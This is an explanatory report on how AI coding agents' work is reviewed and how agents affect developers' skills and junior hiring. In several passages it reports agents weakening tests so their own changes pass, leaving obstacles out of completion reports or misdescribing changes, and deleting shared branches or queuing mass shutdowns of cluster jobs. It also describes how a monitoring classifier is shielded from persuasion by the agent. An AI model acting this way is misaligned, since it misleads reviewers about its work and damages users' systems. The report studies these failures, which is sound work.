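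Projects that skip some reviews seem to choose which ones by risk. They left unreviewed 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their changes that reorganised code and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the share varied only from 8% to 14%. Skipping tests looks less risky because a faulty test does no immediate damage, but later reviewers rely on those tests. The lack of review would most help an agent that weakens a test to get its own change through, which is a common form of reward hacking.

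Even the labels "agent" and "human" are unreliable, because a developer can have an agent write a change and submit it from her own account. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests from their human group after finding signs that bots or AI tools had produced them. *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) examined two projects that make software for running language models. In one, vLLM, automated accounts had submitted only 31 of about 18,200 merged pull requests, including seven from Copilot. The researchers conclude that people drove the project's growth, but the type of account that submitted a change doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote it.

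### Acceptance, delays and rejection

Maintainers merged 61% of the 11,048 closed pull requests in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* and rejected the rest. A gap between this and the acceptance rate for people's work would not by itself show a difference in quality. Developers choose which tasks to give agents, and earlier research summarised in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests tend to be smaller and change fewer parts of the code. A project that merges without review will also have a high acceptance rate, even if the code is poor.

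Rejections are just as hard to interpret. A maintainer may close a good change because someone else has already fixed the bug, and a user can easily have an agent write three versions of a fix and keep only one. Reviewers' comments are better evidence of what concerns them. Haider and Zimmermann sorted 19,450 comments on agents' code into 12 themes, and the most common was whether the code worked correctly. METR's maintainers likewise rejected many patches for not fixing the underlying problem.

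Review takes somewhat longer when AI wrote the code. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. At the company that doubled its pull requests, AI-written code took longer to merge but didn't go through extra rounds. Each reviewer's load had also doubled at that company, so even small delays add up.

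Among vLLM pull requests since January 2025, regardless of who wrote them, the median time from opening to merge was about a day, but the slowest tenth took at least 17 days. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi found that the average number of general comments per merged pull request rose from 0.87 in 2023 to 3.63 in the period since January 2025, although the changes were no bigger. They estimate that bots account for only 15–20% of the increase, based partly on a check of ten recent pull requests. Without a comparison group, they can't tell whether AI-written code needed more discussion or the project had more people available to comment.

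### Can AI review AI?

Automated reviewers are useful for local problems. Tufano and colleagues found that automated review handles simple changes more reliably than changes that require a broad understanding of the codebase, so it should be better at catching a missing check in one function than a change that breaks an unrelated feature. Duma and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that developers act on an AI comment more often if it includes a specific code change.

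AI reviewers don't necessarily save time. Some studies found that they added comments without making reviews any faster, and developers have to work out which comments are right. Many developers treat the comments as advice.

An AI reviewer built on the same model as the coding agent may miss the same faults the agent does. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 30% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of faults will get past both. If they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer catches nothing new and 30% still get through.

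The evidence suggests that models share some but not all of their errors. In Sun and colleagues' study, agents asked to review their own insecure code usually found the flaw, so asking a model to look for a problem can help even if it made the mistake. The flaws they missed may include some that the model doesn't recognise at all, and a second copy would probably miss many of those too.

A reviewer who reads the author's explanation can also repeat the author's mistake. Auto mode's classifier, itself a Claude model, sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's messages. Anthropic designed it this way so that the agent couldn't persuade it by claiming, for example, that the user had already agreed. Showing the classifier the agent's messages and tool output made it worse at catching overeager actions. The same precaution might help in code review, where an automated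 reviewer could judge the change against the original request before reading the agent's description.

These results don't show how much safer it is to use a reviewer from a different company. To measure that, researchers would have to plant the same faults in code written by several models and have every model review all of it.

### What agents leave out of their reports

Reviewers usually read the agent's description before the code, so an inaccurate description may lead them to look in the wrong place. Gong and colleagues found that agents sometimes misdescribe their own changes, and that pull requests with inaccurate descriptions are less likely to be accepted and take longer to merge. In these cases, reviewers can catch the error by comparing the description with the code.

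Omissions in an agent's report are harder to catch. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two of its tests, its two new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Suppose an agent can't find the sample data it needs to test an import feature, but writes the feature anyway and reports that it is finished. The code in the pull request may look reasonable, and the reviewer can't tell from it that the agent never ran the feature on real data.

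According to OpenAI's safety summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models performed about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of the company's other alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. A model can therefore follow the rules well and still give an incomplete account of its work. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions, but developers who run the same model in another harness may not get this benefit.

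Reports on an agent's work are safest when the agent doesn't write them. A harness already records which commands ran and whether they failed, so it could attach that record to the pull request. A reviewer could then see that the agent had never tested the import feature, regardless of what the agent wrote in its summary.

### After release, and a rule about deletion

Later changes to merged code give some idea of what reviewers missed. *Who Finishes the Job?* summarises work by Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers modify agents' code less often than people's code. When they do modify it, they are more likely to be correcting a fault than adapting the code to a new need. Developers may modify agents' code less often because it is sound, or because it sits in places that nobody needs to change. The corrections suggest that some faults get past review.

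Agents can also damage live systems without releasing any code. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and deleted those whose names matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The deletion wouldn't have appeared in a pull request, so a reviewer couldn't have prevented it.

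Anthropic designed auto mode to block this kind of action. Auto mode treats anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees to it, so a vague request to tidy up doesn't permit a mass deletion. The company later began showing the classifier any unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it, and made auto mode the default for its own staff.

The rule has since stopped at least one much larger accident. During a long session, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running together on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. But the rule depends on the classifier correctly identifying what the user agreed to, and most of its known misses are mistakes about this. Anthropic still tells users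 to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

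## What happens to developers' skills?

To catch an agent's mistake, a developer has to know what the code should have done. Developers have mostly learned this by writing and fixing code themselves, and agents now do much of that work. This raises three concerns, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | A good test | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People learn less when AI helps them | Teach people something new with or without AI, then test everyone without it | Several trials, mostly with students or chat assistants |
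| Experienced developers lose skills they stop using | Test the same developers before and after months of using agents, alongside a group that doesn't use them | Personal accounts and records of how developers work |
| Developers understand their own code less | Ask people about code they have produced or maintain | Small experiments and practitioners' accounts |

### An hour with an unfamiliar library

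Trio is a Python library for programs that do several things at once, such as waiting for a download while running a timer. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio. Most were professional or freelance developers, and more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, so they were new to the library but not to programming. The trial went like this:

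1. Everyone did a short warm-up task without AI.
2. The researchers randomly assigned 26 people to work with an AI chat assistant and 26 to work without one. Both groups could search the web.
3. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They had to write a timer that keeps printing while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and copes with missing ones. The researchers told them to work as fast as they could.
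4. Everyone took a 14-question quiz about Trio without AI.

The assistant ran on GPT-4o, could see the participant's code and could write complete solutions to both tasks.

According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, all the AI users completed the second task, while four people without AI ran out of time. AI saved little time partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

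The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more practice with errors. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for AI users, and errors involving Trio's central ideas were much more common without AI.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

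| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| For a few questions at first, then to write all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| To fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| To explain concepts only | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| To write code and explain it | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| To write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

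The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. But the groups are tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant, so these differences don't show that asking for explanations protects learning. Someone who asks how Trio works may be more curious, or know more about similar libraries, and might have scored well anyway.

The trial tested a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more, because composing a question makes people think about the problem and agents require less of this. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it. The participants also had less reason to learn than a developer who will need the library again next week, since they earned a flat $150 and were trying to finish quickly.

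The study is good evidence that people who finish an unfamiliar task with AI's help tend to learn less from it. Some readers took it as proof that AI makes people "slower and dumber", a reading that the software engineer Sean Goedecke questions in *How does AI impact skill formation?* The study doesn't prove this, because AI users were no slower and the quiz measured what people learned about one library in about an hour.

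### Giving up when the assistant disappears

AI might also make people less willing to struggle with a problem alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension.

In the larger fractions experiment, people practised on 11 problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems. The group that had GPT-5 solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for the others. It also skipped more problems (10% compared with 7%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

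An earlier experiment found larger gaps. The AI group solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the experiment excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. The larger experiment fixed this flaw by testing participants before the practice began.

The tasks have little in common with software work, except that a developer whose agent stops working during an outage also has to continue alone after getting quick answers for a while. The experiment took about 15 minutes, the assistant had the correct answers in advance, and participants lost nothing by skipping a problem. A developer usually can't skip a bug that is holding up a release, and she can run the code to find out more. Most adults have also worked with fractions before, so the lower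 scores may reflect less practice that day rather than a failure to learn something new. The study is weak evidence that the same effect exists in programming, but it is a reason to look for it there.

### Students learn less, unless the tool makes them work

Results from programming courses mostly agree with Shen and Tamkin's. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found significant learning gains only when students could still use AI during the test. Those gains show what students can do with the tool, so they are poor evidence of lasting skill.

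*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI with 26 who didn't. The AI users scored 89% on the coding assessment, compared with 69% for the others. But immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI users could accurately recall a line of code, compared with 85% of the others. The gap in retention quiz scores was the same 48 hours later, so the AI users seem to have learned less at the start rather than forgotten it faster. On one task, the students without AI worked for nearly twice as long, which may explain part of the difference.

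Some trials have found no harm to learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews experiments that later tested people without AI. In one programming trial, students with ChatGPT or another assistant, Iris, did better on the exercise than students with neither, but learned about as much. In a trial outside programming, unrestricted AI tutoring raised exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations, a moderate gain. A restricted version had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant, so limiting AI's help doesn't always improve learning.

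The design of the tool seems to matter. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 learners to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that acted as a teacher, or a system where they wrote, ran and debugged code with guidance. Both the teacher and the guided system withheld complete solutions. Learners improved most with the guided system, whether they had started with high or low scores. This suggests that adding practice with running code to good explanations helps people learn more. But each group had fewer than 20 people. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the guided system is better than ordinary practice.

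### Do experienced developers forget how to code?

There is much less evidence that experienced developers lose skills they already have. In *Stack Underflow* (2026), the software engineer Jarett Malouf describes his job as managing Claude Code and asks how he can manage work he is forgetting how to do. His account shows that some developers worry about this, but people can misjudge their own abilities, as developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged their speed.

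Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports signs of lost skill in medicine and computer science, and a US survey in which 77% of physicians worried about becoming too dependent on AI. Much of the research on lost skills is less conclusive than this suggests. Liu and colleagues describe the evidence before their own study as mostly correlational or based on small samples. Shen and Tamkin's trial found lower scores among AI users at every level of experience, but it measured how much developers learned about a new library, not whether they had lost skills they already had.

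Records of developers' work show no sign of a collapse in effort. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents came into use in their projects, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agents. The amount of coding stayed stable and testing improved slightly. Reviews became faster and less detailed, but this also happened in projects without agents, so agents probably weren't the cause.

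These results concern developers' habits rather than their ability. A developer could submit as many tests as before while getting worse at writing them without help, especially if an agent drafts them. The largest change was a 77% increase in the length of pull request descriptions, which agents can also write.

A proper test of how agents affect developers' skills would take months and need a group of developers who agreed to work without agents. METR has already had trouble finding people who will give up AI for half their tasks. In the meantime, some developers practise deliberately. *Agentic Skill Decay* (Osmani, 2026) recommends forming a hypothesis before prompting, predicting what might fail when reading a change, and occasionally working through a problem by hand. The advice is sensible, but nobody has shown how much practice a developer needs to keep a skill.

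### Finding errors in one's own code

Developers may lose their understanding of a codebase even if their general skills are intact. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested this with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each person wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chat assistant. For a third program, they read only the description. They didn't know they would be tested on their understanding afterwards.

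The researchers then planted errors in the two programs each participant had produced and in a finished version of the third. For example, they changed a plus to a minus or increased a number by one. Participants had to find the errors without running the code.

| Result | Written alone | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
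| Found errors that participants put down to memory | 59% | 34% | – |

People understood code they had written with AI less well than their own code, but considerably better than unfamiliar code. AI cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15, while searching for errors took only 30 seconds longer. The tradeoff could be quite different for larger programs, because each task here involved a single function. Participants were also tested in the same session, when their memories were fresh.

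Developers don't always notice the gap. Of the 33 people who rated their understanding before the test, 12 felt they understood their own program better than the one written with AI, 18 saw no difference, and 3 felt they understood the one written with AI better. Ten people admitted they had checked the generated code only superficially.

*(Im)Paired Programming* tested an actual agent with 54 computer science students, who built a variation of tic-tac-toe on a web page. One group used an agent that edited the files directly, and the other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, which students had to adapt. Afterwards, the agent group scored much lower than the chatbot group on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a particular line changed.

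Careful review seemed to help. Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78% on these questions, compared with 62% for those who accepted edits simply by sending the next prompt. But the careful reviewers already knew more about web programming, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average. Students tended to understand code better when it was shorter and had fewer comments, which suggests that agents could help by writing less. However, the study had no group without AI, and students have less reason than employees to remember how a practice project works.

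### When nobody on the team knows why

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses the term "cognitive debt" for a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of its software. Suppose agents build a company's billing system over six months, and then a customer disputes an invoice. The team can see that the code rounds the price before adding tax, but nobody remembers whether a contract requires this or an agent chose it arbitrarily, and the tests pass in both cases.

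Developers have always worked with code they only partly understood, and they forget their own code. Agents could make this problem grow faster because a team can now add working code before anyone understands it. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), developers describe accepting code that they couldn't yet explain or safely modify. Some then had an agent maintain it and relied on tests to catch mistakes.

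Developers who accept code without reviewing it can lose their understanding of a system, and may then have to leave more decisions about it to AI. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners' written accounts, quotes someone who accepted unreviewed features and was soon "getting lost in [their] own projects". One proposed remedy is for developers to explain each change in their own words before merging it. Asking an agent for the explanation is quicker, but developers may not remember even a plausible explanation.

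These accounts describe a believable problem but don't show how common it is. The experiments by Oertel and colleagues and in *(Im)Paired Programming* tested individuals on small programs. To measure a team's cognitive debt, researchers would have to track what whole teams know about their systems over months or years.

### The machine-code argument

Losing a skill matters less if nobody needs it. Early programmers wrote machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out. Compilers now translate languages such as C into machine code. Most developers today can't write machine code by hand, and few people regard this as a crisis. Perhaps developers will also stop needing to write Python by hand, and will become better at specifying tasks and judging results.

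This is already partly happening. The "supervisory engineering work" that Vella and Blincoe describe requires skills that many developers previously used less often. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because developers can quickly correct syntax mistakes with an AI query or a web search. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) predicts that agents will supply more of the software engineering knowledge, while people contribute knowledge of their organisation and its goals.

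The comparison with compilers is imperfect because a request to an agent leaves many details for the agent to fill in. A programming language has exact rules, so a developer can work out what a program does from the source code and rarely needs to check the compiler's output. With an agent, she can't tell from the request alone whether the details were filled in correctly. She has to read the code, test it, or trust someone who has.

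Trio's users often forget to write "await", a word that must come before some Python functions for them to run. If an agent leaves it out of a line meant to save a customer's record, the program never saves the record, although it may carry on with only a warning. A reviewer who has made this mistake herself will probably spot it, but one who has always let an agent fix such errors may think the line is fine.

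Shen and Tamkin chose their quiz topics with this kind of oversight in mind. Debugging helps a developer work out why code fails, code reading helps her see what it does, and understanding the concepts helps her judge whether the approach is right. The largest gap in their trial was in debugging. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, students with stronger web skills also understood their code better, even though weaker students with an agent submitted first versions that were just as good. At least for now, developers still need some of their old programming skills to oversee agents. This would change if agents, or other tools that check their work, became reliable enough that people rarely had to read code.

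### Fewer first jobs

Developers have usually gained experience early in their careers by fixing small bugs and building simple features while senior colleagues reviewed their work. Agents are good at many of these tasks, so companies may see less reason to hire beginners.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) looked for signs of this in records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the US. After ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, adjusted for changes affecting a whole company. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable. *Vibe Coding* reports that by September 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20% from its late-2022 peak.

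The gap has since grown. In an August update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues put it at 19%, though they still find no widespread loss of jobs to AI.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, instead used the résumés of 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 companies. They counted a company as having adopted generative AI if it had advertised for people to integrate it. Junior employment in these companies fell relative to senior employment. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that this came mainly from slower hiring of juniors rather than more departures. Companies that advertise for AI specialists may differ from others, so they might have changed their hiring even without adopting AI.

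The fall in young people's employment has several proposed explanations besides AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates, while other critics pointed to overhiring by technology companies, distortions from remote work and after-effects of the pandemic. The timing also weakens the AI explanation. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) reports that software job postings on Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI-exposed jobs in general.

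Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to some of these objections. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they accept that interest rates affect overall employment but argue that rates don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Their original result also holds when they leave out technology companies and jobs that people can do remotely.

A hiring freeze that applies to all ages can look like discrimination against juniors. Suppose a company employs 100 developers aged 22 to 25, with 25 of each age, and 400 older ones. For a year it hires nobody and nobody leaves. The 25 who turn 26 join the older group, so the younger group shrinks by 25% and the older group grows by about 6%. Adjusting for company-wide changes removes this effect only if the company cuts hiring about equally in all kinds of jobs. If it freezes only software hiring, the drop in young developers will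 look like an effect of AI exposure.

The newest figures are mixed. Hollingsworth and Forster put unemployment among recent US graduates in computer science and computer engineering at about 7.1%, but attribute part of this to the many students who chose these subjects during the coding boom. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) covers a study that, unlike the Stanford research, did not find that AI had hurt graduates' hiring. There is strong evidence that young developers have had a harder time since 2022. AI probably contributed, since the gap has kept growing well after the pandemic hiring boom ended, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from those of other causes.

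South Korea has had an even sharper decline. According to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), advertisements for IT jobs fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% were for entry-level positions. Leading technology companies used to recruit new engineers in large groups each year, but they have stopped open recruitment of juniors and now mostly hire experienced people.

It can be reasonable for a single company to stop training beginners, because training takes senior developers' time and a trained junior may leave for a competitor. But if most companies do this, fewer people will become experienced developers. If agents still need skilled supervision in ten years, those companies will be competing for a shrinking group of people who can provide it.
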